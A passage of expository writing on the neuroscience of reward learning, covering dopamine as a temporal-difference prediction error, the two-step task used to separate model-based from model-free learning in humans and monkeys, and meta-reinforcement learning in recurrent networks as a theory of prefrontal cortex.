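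Rats first learned that a sound meant they could get sucrose by putting their heads into a port. Then the sound and a light came on together before the same sucrose. Since the sound already predicted the sucrose, the rats should have learned little about the light. In one group, Steinberg and colleagues added an artificial prediction error by using a laser to fire the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain for one second as the sucrose arrived. One comparison group received the same laser pulses but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to them. The other had the gene but received the stimulation between trials, when it could not affect what the rats learned about the light.

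A day later the light came on alone, without sucrose. On the first trial the rats with the well-timed stimulation spent more time in the port than either comparison group, so they had learned about the light, which blocking would normally have prevented. Over all three test trials the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The rats may have learned to stop responding because the test gave no sucrose.

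A more enjoyable reward would also have undone blocking, so Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation made the sucrose more enjoyable. They stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavors, and the rats' preferences did not change.

In a further experiment, the same stimulation slowed unlearning. When water replaced the sucrose, the comparison rats quickly lost interest in the port, while the stimulated rats largely kept visiting it. The next day, with no stimulation, these rats still entered the port faster than the comparison rats, although they no longer spent more time there. Dudhabhate and Costa report that other experimenters have since briefly silenced dopamine neurons, and that this mimics a negative error.

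These experiments concern dopamine at the time of reward, where TD learning and the Rescorla–Wagner rule agree. In TD learning, the burst at a *cue* is also an error, which can teach an animal about whatever came before the cue. The burst might instead carry only the cue's prediction of reward. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, tested these two possibilities by suppressing dopamine at the start of a cue. If the burst is the prediction, suppressing it should weaken blocking, because the reward would again come as a surprise. If it is an error, blocking should survive, but second-order conditioning, such as the dog's response to the click, should fail. Maes and colleagues found the second pattern. This is one of the best pieces of evidence for the temporal part of TD learning,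 because the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives no reason for the cue to produce an error.

### The missing slide back in time

One prediction of TD learning went unconfirmed for decades. When a cue comes several seconds before a reward, TD learning should update the value of each moment in between using the value of the next. Over many trials, the dopamine burst should therefore move gradually back from the reward to the cue, much as the error reached the tone before the light in the worked example. Experimenters instead saw the burst fade at the reward and grow at the cue.

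This did not refute TD learning. If each cue leaves a long-lasting trace, as in Sutton and Barto's 1981 model, a reward can correct the cue's prediction directly, and the error skips most of the interval between them. But because TD learning allows both a gradual shift and a jump, observing either one gives it little support unless something else determines the length of the trace.

In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) observed the dopamine response in mice sliding gradually from reward to cue, both in the activity of dopamine cells and in dopamine release in the ventral striatum. Earlier studies had missed this slide, so it probably appears only under some conditions. Still, Amo and colleagues showed that the brain can produce a pattern theorists had derived from the TD algorithm. A direct jump from reward to cue would not have distinguished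 TD learning from its rivals.

In the Harvard preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) write that dopamine signals resemble TD errors in many ways, but that the neural mechanism producing them is still unknown. They stimulated dopamine fibers directly instead of giving natural rewards, while recording from large numbers of neurons, and argue that the circuit for TD learning is built in.

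### What researchers dispute

Researchers rarely doubt the three original observations, but they disagree about how many dopamine signals fit the pattern and whether TD learning is the calculation behind it. Dudhabhate and Costa note that dopamine mostly follows the simple TD model in tasks that a simple TD learner could solve, and departs from it when animals do something more complicated. The first step in the argument from precedent is therefore well supported if it means that TD errors describe many dopamine responses in simple tasks, but much less so if it means that the brain runs Sutton and Barto's algorithm.

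Dopamine neurons that send fibers to different places differ in their activity and in which genes they express. The prediction-error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Menegas and colleagues found it there but not at the posterior end of the striatum.

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, tracked dopamine release in mice from their first day on a task until they were experts. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the center for a drop of water. Of 40 mice, 30 learned the task, typically after about 19 days. In the outer part of the dorsal striatum, dopamine release at first responded to the water, then shifted to the pattern, and dropped after mistakes, much as in Schultz's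 monkeys. In the inner part, water had almost no effect on dopamine release, even at the start.

Even the outer part did not exactly follow a standard reward prediction error. Some mice watched for the pattern on one side and turned the wheel the other way whenever they did not see it. They were equally accurate on both sides, so a standard TD learner using every available clue would predict the same value for a pattern on either side. Yet dopamine responded strongly only to the pattern on the side the mouse had learned about. Liebana and colleagues reproduced this with a many-layered neural network in which several teaching signals each trained only part of the network.

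Defenders of TD learning can account for much of this. Several groups have proposed that the brain learns many predicted values in parallel, and that different dopamine neurons signal errors in different predictions. Researchers have explained differences in the neurons' optimism similarly. But these proposals replace a theory with one error signal, which could have failed in many ways, with a family of theories that is harder to refute.

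In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the ventral striatum climbs steadily as rats approach a reward they fully expect. A trained TD learner should have no prediction error during such an approach. Some neuroscientists took these ramps as a sign that dopamine signals predicted value or motivation. Others replied that a TD learner would produce ramps if its sense of closeness to the goal grew faster and faster as it approached. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the predicted values at three successive points are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.42. Researchers also used a TD model to predict how dopamine would change as a virtual corridor grew darker on the way to a reward, and dopamine in mice rose and then fell as predicted.

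**Learning backwards from rewards.** A more radical alternative comes from a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. A TD learner asks what a cue will lead to. In the model of Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, an animal that gets a reward looks back and asks what came before it. It learns how often the cue precedes the reward, and converts this into how often the reward follows the cue by Bayes' rule:

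$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \dfrac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$

In Jeong and colleagues' model, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it. If a tone comes before every reward but sounds twice as often as rewards arrive, the animal concludes that the tone leads to reward half the time. Dopamine, in this model, controls when the backward-looking learning takes place. Jeong and colleagues report that in eight tests comparing their model with the TD account, every animal's results fit their model and challenged the TD account.

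Supporters of TD learning responded with another test. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of cue and reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The backward-looking model did not predict this difference. TD learning can explain it if the time between trials has a predicted value of its own. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the original cue signals a smaller improvement. Announced rewards don't raise it, because they are credited to the cue that announces them.

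**The time between rewards.** A finding from the San Francisco group is harder to explain with TD learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. The groups differed mainly in the time between trials.

| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total training time |
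|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 17 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

With waits of up to ten minutes between trials, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training, regardless of how many trials it contained. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the one-minute wait and after 3.6 with the ten-minute wait. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate η corrects the same fraction of its error on every trial, so it should learn far more from ten times as many trials.

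Burke and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given fifty, so having fewer trials a day was not enough to speed up learning. Extra tones that predicted nothing did not slow learning when rewards stayed ten minutes apart. When the tone came every minute but sugar water followed only half the time, the mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94, so they needed about the same number of tones.

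Backward-looking learning explains this. The animal updates its estimate only when a reward arrives, and that estimate has to cover the same stretch of the past as its running count of cues and rewards. So if rewards are ten times rarer, each one must have ten times the weight.

A TD learner can imitate the result if its learning rate rises with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues found that this fit behavior approximately, but the model still needed more total time when trials were far apart and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. They call the adjustment ad hoc, because a TD learner updates at every moment and nothing in the algorithm makes it wait for rewards. The criticism of the model is fair, but it leaves open whether dopamine signals an error, since a brain could learn from reward prediction errors at a rate set by some other process.

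In the 1997 simulation, the learner picks up the timing of the reward well before the burst reaches the earliest cue, so a missing reward should produce a dip early in training. But in Burke and colleagues' mice that got sugar water half the time, the response to the tone emerged after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and the dip only after 107. They grant that a TD model that learned reward timing later might account for this, but say that this explanation conflicts with the gradual slide that Amo and colleagues observed. The 2026 result is limited because the strict proportion broke down at a wait of one hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3, and because the same laboratory devised both the experiment and the theory it favors.

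Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that one number for how good things are is too little to learn from, because an animal with no other information might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Later experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn about more than that one number. In *Optogenetic Blockade of Dopamine Transients Prevents Learning Induced by Changes in Reward Features* (2017), Chang, Gardner and colleagues changed the flavor of an expected reward without making it better or worse. Rats normally learn from such a change, but they did not when the researchers suppressed the brief dopamine bursts. Even without any reward, rats that see one neutral cue follow another learn the connection, and silencing dopamine neurons during the transition between the cues prevents this.

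These results also change how Steinberg's experiment can be interpreted. Her rats learned something about the light, but their searching the port for sucrose could mean either that the light had gained predicted value or that it simply reminded them of sucrose. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments that separated these possibilities by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together, with and without reward. The cues became linked to the events that followed them but did not gain value of their own. Some researchers now propose that dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world, including reward.

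Dopamine signals may reflect both TD learning and learning about the structure of the world. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats foraged in a maze whose paths and rewards kept changing, and dopamine tracked the predicted value of each place. After a reward, some values changed step by step back along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Others changed throughout the maze, including in places the rat had not just passed through, as if the rat had inferred them from an internal map.

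## Model-based and model-free learning in people: the two-step task, 2005 to 2026

The rats in the changing maze seemed to learn both step by step, along the path they had just taken, and all at once, as if from an internal map. Programmers had long made a similar distinction. A *model-free* learner stores predicted values and chooses by comparing them, as Q-learning does. A *model-based* learner stores what leads to what, and chooses by working out where each action would take it and how much reward it would find there.

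Suppose two drivers always turn left at a junction because that is the quicker way to work. One morning they hear on the radio that the bridge on that road has closed. The model-based driver turns right, while the model-free driver still turns left and may sit through several traffic jams before the predicted value of turning left drops below that of turning right. On every other morning, the model-free driver arrives just as early with hardly any thought.

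### Habits and goals

Psychologists had their own distinction, between habits and goal-directed actions, and they tested for it by making the goal less desirable. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual procedure. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavor and another lever for pellets of a different flavor. The experimenter then makes one flavor undesirable, for instance by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and returns the animal to the levers. Neither lever now gives food, so the animal can't learn from new pellets. If it presses to get a particular pellet, it will avoid the lever for the undesirable flavor. If it presses because pressing produced food in the past, it will treat the two levers alike. Animals usually avoid that lever when tested early in training, but after long training under the right conditions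 they treat both levers alike.

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this result in the programmers' terms, proposing that the brain contains both kinds of learner. In their account, dopamine trains a model-free learner that produces habits, located in part of the striatum, while a model-based learner in the prefrontal cortex produces goal-directed actions. The brain estimates how uncertain each learner's predictions are and follows the more certain learner.

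Early in training this favors the planner, which learns more from each experience because one visit to a place improves its estimates for every route that leads there. The stored predictions start out wrong, and their errors spread because bootstrapping updates each prediction from others. After long training the stored predictions become accurate, but planning many steps ahead still involves errors and shortcuts. Control therefore passes to the habit, and the animal keeps pressing the lever for a pellet it no longer wants.

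The lever experiment devalues the reward only once, so it gives little information about how an animal combines the two strategies. To measure that, researchers needed a task in which habit and planning repeatedly lead to different choices.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed one and had 17 healthy adults play 201 rounds each in a brain scanner. In every round, the player had two seconds to choose between two boxes labeled with Tibetan characters, whose meanings had nothing to do with the game. Call them A and B. The choice led to one of two new screens, for example a pink one or a blue one, each with its own pair of boxes. The player chose again and won either a pound coin or nothing. (Players took home a fifth of their winnings.)

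Box A led to the pink screen 70% of the time, a *common* transition, and to the blue screen the other 30%, a *rare* transition. For box B the proportions were reversed. Players knew that these proportions never changed, but they had to find out for themselves which box usually led to which screen. Each of the four boxes on the colored screens had its own chance of paying out, which drifted slowly and at random between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning which box was best.

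Suppose a player chooses A, reaches the blue screen by a rare transition, picks a box there and wins a pound. Every predicted value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.6.

A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward. The predicted value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, while B stays at 0.5, so the learner will probably choose A again.

A model-based learner credits the box on the blue screen, whose predicted value rises to 0.8. The best box on the pink screen stays at 0.5. The learner then works out what A and B are worth from how often each leads to each screen:

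$V(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.59$

$V(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.71$

In the two-step task, a model-based learner that chooses A and wins after a rare transition will probably switch to B, because B usually leads to the state where it won. Similarly, if the harbor bus is diverted to the old town and a passenger has an excellent lunch there, she should take the old town bus next week.

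The two learners also disagree after a rare transition that ends without a reward:

| Last round | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

The model-free column is based on the assumption that the coin directly changes the predicted value of the first choice. In the simplest TD learning, A's predicted value would change based only on the predicted value of the box chosen on the next screen, so the coin would affect it only in later rounds. Daw and colleagues used a setting λ to mix the two, from 0 (only the next prediction counts) to 1 (only the coin counts). For the typical player, λ was 0.57.

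The players' choices showed signs of both kinds of learning. Players were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of the reward also depended on the type of transition, as planning requires. Daw and colleagues then fitted a program that ran both learners and took a weighted average of their predicted values. The median weights were 61% for the model-free learner and 39% for the model-based one. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 players, the planning effect in 10, and both in seven.

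### Planning in the striatum

Daw and colleagues expected the scans to show a cleaner separation. If dopamine trains only the model-free learner, then prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, where much of the dopamine goes, should not depend on whether a transition was common or rare, even in people whose choices do.

For each player, Daw and colleagues calculated the errors a model-free learner would have made and how much these differed from the errors of a learner that used model-based predictions. On both sides of the brain, this difference helped to explain parts of the striatal signal that the model-free errors did not, which would not have happened if the signal were purely model-free. Players whose choices showed more planning also tended to have a larger model-based component in the signal.

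This is limited evidence about dopamine. The correlation between brain and behavior came from 17 people. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which in the striatum reflects input from the cortex and local activity as well as dopamine. Daw and colleagues warned that the model-based part of the signal might not come from dopamine.

A planner also has no obvious use for such an error, because it needs to learn how often A leads to pink and how often each box pays, not a running estimate of total future reward. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planner might act as a critic and train a model-free actor, which could later carry out the planner's recommendations without planning. Richard Sutton had built a similar program, Dyna, which used a learned model of the world to generate imaginary experiences and trained a model-free learner on them. If the brain does this, a habit may be the stored result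 of earlier planning, and the sharp division of 2005 becomes harder to maintain.

### Model-free programs that look like planners

The task soon became popular. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, write that it is widely considered a "gold standard" for measuring the two strategies in people. But its usefulness depends on whether the patterns in the table show which kind of learner produced them.

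Akam and colleagues tested this with simulated players whose learning rules they had written themselves. They used a simplified version of the task, suitable for animals. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and each colored screen had only one box. One box gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped every 50 rounds. One simulated player learned only from whether it won, so it could not take account of rare transitions. Yet it produced the planner's pattern of repeating and switching.

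This happens because of what the program already preferred before each round. When it strongly favors A, A is usually the right choice at the time, and a right choice is more likely than a wrong one to lead to a reward after a common transition or a miss after a rare one. A planner would repeat its choice after these outcomes. The program does too, but only because it already preferred A. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice had been correct.

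The effect was so small in the original task, where outcomes depend more on chance, that they did not think it cast doubt on the human results. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise showed that fairly small changes to the design can make purely model-free programs appear to plan.

The problem is harder to solve with better statistics when the learner represents the task differently from the experimenter. Akam and colleagues built a program that used the location of the last reward as a cue. Through ordinary model-free learning, it learned four fixed responses: after a win on pink choose A, after a win on blue choose B, after a miss on pink choose B, and after a miss on blue choose A. These match the planner's column of the table exactly, but the program produces them without predicting where A or B will lead. Experimenters can still distinguish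 it from a planner because its choices depend only on the last round, whereas a planner's choices reflect many earlier rounds.

They could not detect a more sophisticated program that way. It kept a running estimate of which screen was better and had a fixed response for each possibility. People do something similar when they learn to take the back road at rush hour. The program earned about as much as the planner and behaved much like it. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which program fitted the choices better in simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, but a person usually plays about 200 and may not follow any of the programs exactly.

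They doubted that strategies of this kind explain most of the human results, because the players had little time to develop them and the experimenters had explained how the task worked. The objection is more serious for animals, which train for much longer. DeepMind researchers later strengthened the objection by using a model-free method to train a network that also behaved like a planner on a simulated two-step task.

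### Whether planning pays

Planning does not win people more money in the original two-step task, which removes one reason to expect them to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the best model-free program won 55.8% of rounds and the best planner 55.7%, compared with 50% for a program that chose at random.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, confirmed this over a wide range of settings and found five causes:

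- The boxes' chances of paying are too similar for the choice to matter much.
- They drift so slowly that a model-free learner can keep up.
- Rare transitions often send the planner to the wrong screen.
- With two boxes on each screen, both screens usually have a decent one.
- A single win or miss says little about how good a box is.

Fixing any one of these made little difference, but when Kool and colleagues fixed all five, the link between planning and reward became about 230 times stronger.

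They then tried the new design on people recruited online. Players chose between two spaceships, each of which always flew to its own planet, where an alien gave them between −4 and 5 points. A second pair of spaceships flew to the same two planets. After a good result with one pair, a planner would know at once which ship to choose from the other pair, but a model-free learner would have to learn about each pair separately. Other players did the original task with the same pictures.

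Kool and colleagues analyzed data from 381 people after exclusions. The median weight on planning was 0.48 in the new task and 0.27 in the original. Players who planned more won more in the new task (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation in the original (0.10) was not reliable.

Kool and colleagues suggest that people plan more when planning brings more reward. They acknowledge that the difference may have another cause, such as the predictable flights or the risk of losing points. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use.

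The weight of 0.27 is uncertain because two standard statistical criteria supported different models of the players who did the original task. One supported a mixture of strategies, while the other, which penalizes complexity more heavily, supported a purely model-free learner. Kool and colleagues kept the mixture partly for consistency with earlier studies. A researcher who followed the stricter criterion could have reported from the same choices that this group did not plan at all.

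### Planners with the wrong map

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, they found that players given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. They think earlier players may have been planning all along, but with a mistaken idea of the game.

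For example, a player who chooses A, lands on blue and wins may conclude that A now leads to blue, and choose A again to get back there. She is planning, but the table assigns her choice to a model-free learner. Akam and colleagues showed the same thing in one simulation, where they programmed a planner to revise its beliefs about the transitions heavily after every round. Its choices depended mainly on whether it had just won and on which kind of transition had occurred, and much less on the combination of the two that marks a planner.

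The original study took some care with its instructions, telling players that the transitions were fixed and having them practice for 50 rounds. But a box still led somewhere unexpected 30% of the time for no apparent reason, and people tend to look for an explanation. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) gave players one through a story, which involved magic carpets in a version for 21 people and spaceships in another for 24.

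Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, also concluded that whether people plan in such tasks depends mostly on what they explicitly know about the tasks. But knowledge may not be enough to make people plan. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, tracked people's mouse movements and found signs that they knew a task's structure even when their choices did not show it.

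The same choices may therefore come from a mixture of habit and planning, from pure planning with a wrong model of the task, or from a person who can plan but doesn't bother to. This ambiguity matters because researchers use the task to study mental illness. In 2025, *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* drew on five samples of people whose planning had been measured with versions of the task. If a low score partly reflects confusion about the rules, it is a poor guide to whether someone is prone to habits.

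### More than two strategies

Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn objected to the division between model-based and model-free learning in a 2020 review. They argued that researchers had been too confident in matching two algorithms to two mental processes, and would do better to study the components of learning and decision-making.

Model-based learning, model-free learning and mixtures of the two all fail to predict one result of the spaceship experiment. After a win with one pair of ships, players were less likely to choose the matching ship from the other pair than a purely model-free program would have been. Kool and colleagues suspected forgetting, which a program with perfect memory cannot represent, because the task has six options to remember and a ship from the other pair has usually been out of sight for longer.

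There are also algorithms between the two. One is the *successor representation*, which stores how often each later situation tends to follow the present one, and combines this with the current reward in each of them:

$V(\text{now}) = \sum_s M(\text{now}, s)\, R(s)$

Here $M(\text{now}, s)$ is the number of future visits to situation $s$ the learner expects, with later visits counting for less, and $R(s)$ is the reward there. An office worker who relies on $M$ has learned that the left corridor ends at the canteen. If the food becomes inedible, $R$ changes and she stops going left at once, as a planner would. If she hears that the door at the end of that corridor now opens onto the parking lot, she keeps going left until she has walked the new route, whereas a planner would stop.

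In two experiments, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted more easily to changed rewards than to a changed sequence of events. Akam and colleagues think that model-based and model-free learning are better seen as a spectrum than as two separate categories.

### Recordings from monkeys

Neural recordings might show which algorithm someone is using if their choices cannot. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, recorded from 661 neurons in two macaques playing a version of the two-step task for juice. The monkeys used both strategies but relied more on planning. In this version, planning did increase reward, but only slightly. A simulated planner earned 1.30 units of reward per round, compared with 1.24 for a model-free learner and 1.00 for a random player.

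Miranda and colleagues recorded from two areas of prefrontal cortex and two parts of the striatum, the caudate and the putamen. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the prefrontal areas, most strongly tracked whether a transition had been common or rare. They also signaled the combination of the last round's choice, transition and reward, which a planner needs for its next choice.

After a common transition, neurons in the caudate responded more positively to the value of the option the monkey had chosen than to the value of the option it had rejected. After a rare transition, this pattern reversed. The reversal is consistent with planning, because the monkey had arrived where the rejected option usually leads.

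The activity of neurons in both parts of the striatum also somewhat resembled a reward prediction error, rising when the current reward was large and falling when the previous one had been large. Even in the putamen, which earlier work had linked with habits, 24% of the neurons tracked the values predicted by model-based planning and not the model-free ones. This supports the mixture of model-based and model-free signals that Daw and colleagues saw in the human striatum, although these were striatal neurons and not the dopamine neurons that project to them.

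Even these recordings do not settle which algorithm the monkeys used. Miranda and colleagues caution that the signals that look like planning may instead be estimates of a hidden state, such as which screen is currently better, and that a model-free learner could use these estimates as input. The monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings began, and Akam and colleagues thought such strategies were most plausible after extensive training.

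Experimenters can separate some of the candidates by changing the task. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed the transitions, so that A began to lead mostly to blue. After a win on pink, a learner with the fixed response "choose A" then usually ends up on blue, while a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses B to return to pink.

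The same ambiguity affects the claim that human values grow out of reward learning. Someone who visits her brother every Sunday may do so because visits have a high stored value, because she pictures the afternoon each time, or because earlier planning trained the habit. Reinforcement learning can describe all three explanations, and they predict the same visit on an ordinary Sunday. Their predictions can differ if he moves away or if illness makes him poor company, and a theory of her values has to predict what she will do then.

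## Prefrontal cortex as a learner trained by dopamine, 2016 to 2026

Daw and colleagues' brain scans suggested that prediction errors in the striatum reflect planning, which they should not do if dopamine trains only a model-free learner. To explain this, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), of DeepMind, argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until the cortex can learn through its activity alone, and that this second kind of learning can look like planning. They took the idea from artificial neural networks that two teams had built in 2016.

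### Learning how to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two objects, one of which always covered food. After a set number of trials he replaced both objects with new ones. With much practice, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn about a new pair. They guessed first, and after seeing the result they chose correctly every time.

AI programs in 2016 learned far more slowly than people. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) calculated that the best programs needed as much practice at an Atari game as a person would get by playing for nearly 40 days without rest, whereas a human player had needed two hours. To address this, Duan's team, at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, proposed almost the same design.

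Both teams used a recurrent network, which carries information forward by feeding part of its activity back into itself at the next step. At every step, the network also received its own last action and the reward that followed. The teams trained it by reward on a long series of related tasks, resetting its activity before each one. They then froze its weights (the strengths of its connections) and tested it on new tasks. Any improvement during a task had to come from the network's activity, because its weights could not change.

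The simplest task in the DeepMind study was a pair of slot machines, each with its own randomly drawn chance of paying out. The network had 100 pulls to earn as much as it could before moving on to a new pair. It trained on 20,000 pairs, or two million pulls.

Learning happens in two loops, and the slow one changes the network's weights. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, so when a pull pays more than the critic predicted, the network becomes slightly more likely to make the same choice in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the network's own activity, which depends on the pulls and payouts so far. A fixed preference for the left machine gains nothing in the long run, because the better machine is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Returning to a machine that has been paying well earns more with most pairs, so the small weight changes that favor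 doing so add up.

The fast loop changes only the activity, while the network plays one pair of machines. It is easiest to follow in a version of the task where one machine pays 75% of the time, the other pays 25%, and the player doesn't know which is which. An ideal player has to remember only one number, $n$, which starts at 0. It goes up by 1 when the left machine pays or the right one fails, and down by 1 when the left fails or the right pays. Each change multiplies or divides the odds by 3, so

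$P(\text{left is better}) = \dfrac{3^n}{3^n + 1}$

| Pull | Machine | Result | $n$ | Probability that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | pays | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | left | fails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | fails | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | left | pays | 2 | 0.90 |

After the third pull, the ideal player goes back to the left machine because the right one failed. A simple model-free learner that predicts each machine's value separately would have lowered only its prediction for the right one.

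Nobody programmed such a count into the networks, but when Wang and colleagues examined a trained network for the 2018 paper, they found that its overall pattern of activity moved along a path towards one of two ends, one for each machine. When the machines were hard to tell apart, the activity sometimes moved towards one end, then turned back after later payouts contradicted the early ones.

### What the frozen networks could do

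With their weights frozen, the DeepMind networks lost less to bad choices than two standard hand-designed methods on slot machines whose chances of paying out were unrelated. They did slightly worse than the Gittins index, a mathematically optimal method for such problems. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network did no better than chance.

The networks also exploited regularities in their training tasks. Networks trained on linked machines, where one machine's chance of paying was always 1 minus the other's, did better on linked machines than networks trained on unrelated ones, but worse on unrelated machines. For example, if the left machine pays 60% of the time and the right one 90%, a player who starts on the left and treats each win there as evidence against the right may never switch.

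A harder task had 11 machines and only five pulls per round. One machine paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1. The last machine's payout indicated which machine paid 5. Pulling it first earned an average of 0.85 less than pulling another machine at random. The trained network pulled it once, then pulled the machine that paid 5 for the rest of the round. The two hand-designed methods could not use the clue.

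Duan and colleagues let the network attempt each task several times, kept its activity from one attempt to the next, and trained it to maximize the total reward over all the attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that this encourages the network to explore early, since what it learns can earn reward on later attempts. With five machines and ten pulls, the network earned an average of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index and 5.0 for random choices. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index.

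Duan and colleagues found out why the network fell behind on the long problem. They trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index. So the network was capable of the better procedure, but training by reward had not found it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a learned procedure approaches the best possible one if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best available weights.

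Chance also affects what networks learn in training. The DeepMind team gave its networks a version of Harlow's task that used photographs instead of objects. The successful networks, like Harlow's monkeys, chose correctly from the second trial on. But even with the better of two designs and its best settings, only 43% of training runs reached perfect performance, though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

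### The 2018 theory of prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists had two reasons to want a new theory in 2018. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices and rewards and use them to compute predicted values, so this region seemed to be doing reinforcement learning of its own. Dopamine responses also reflected the structure of tasks, which a simple model-free learner does not represent.

Wang and colleagues made three assumptions, all previously proposed by other researchers. The first is that the prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, is a recurrent network. The second is that dopamine carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the network's connections by a model-free rule. The third is that animals face a series of related tasks. The artificial networks learned to learn under these same conditions. On this theory, dopamine provides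 the slow loop and prefrontal activity provides the fast loop.

The theory gives dopamine a different role from the standard account, in which a dopamine burst changes connections quickly enough to affect the next choice, seconds later. Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no direct evidence for such rapid changes, and cited studies in which the effects took minutes to build up. Their theory predicts that experimenters will not find such rapid effects in the prefrontal network.

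The 2018 paper tested the idea in six simulations, using one simple network design to reproduce the main patterns in earlier experiments. One was based on a study in which people chose between two options whose chances of reward held steady for a while, then began to fluctuate. People gave recent outcomes more weight when the chances were fluctuating, which makes sense because old information goes out of date sooner. The frozen network did this too. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the task was, and suppressing the two that tracked this most closely made the network learn more slowly.

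Wang and colleagues emphasize that the network's learning rate during the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 they used to train its weights. The comparison is loose, because one rate measures how far an outcome shifts the network's choices and the other how far an error shifts its weights. But the weights were frozen during the task, so all the learning there had to come from the network's activity.

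Another simulation modeled an experiment in which monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the sides occasionally swapped. When a monkey discovered that one side had changed, its dopamine response to the other target also changed, before it had any new experience of that target.

Suppose the left side has been giving juice, with a reward of 1, and the two targets appear equally often, so the predicted value before a target appears is 0.5. A learner that stores a separate value for each target predicts 0 for the right one, so the error is −0.5 when the right target appears. Now the left target fails to give juice. The learner with stored values still predicts 0 for the right target until it tries that side. A network that has learned how the task works predicts 1, so the right target produces an error of +0.5. In Wang and colleagues'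 theory, the prefrontal network supplies the predictions from which dopamine neurons compute their errors, so the errors can reflect inferences made outside the dopamine system.

### The two-step task again

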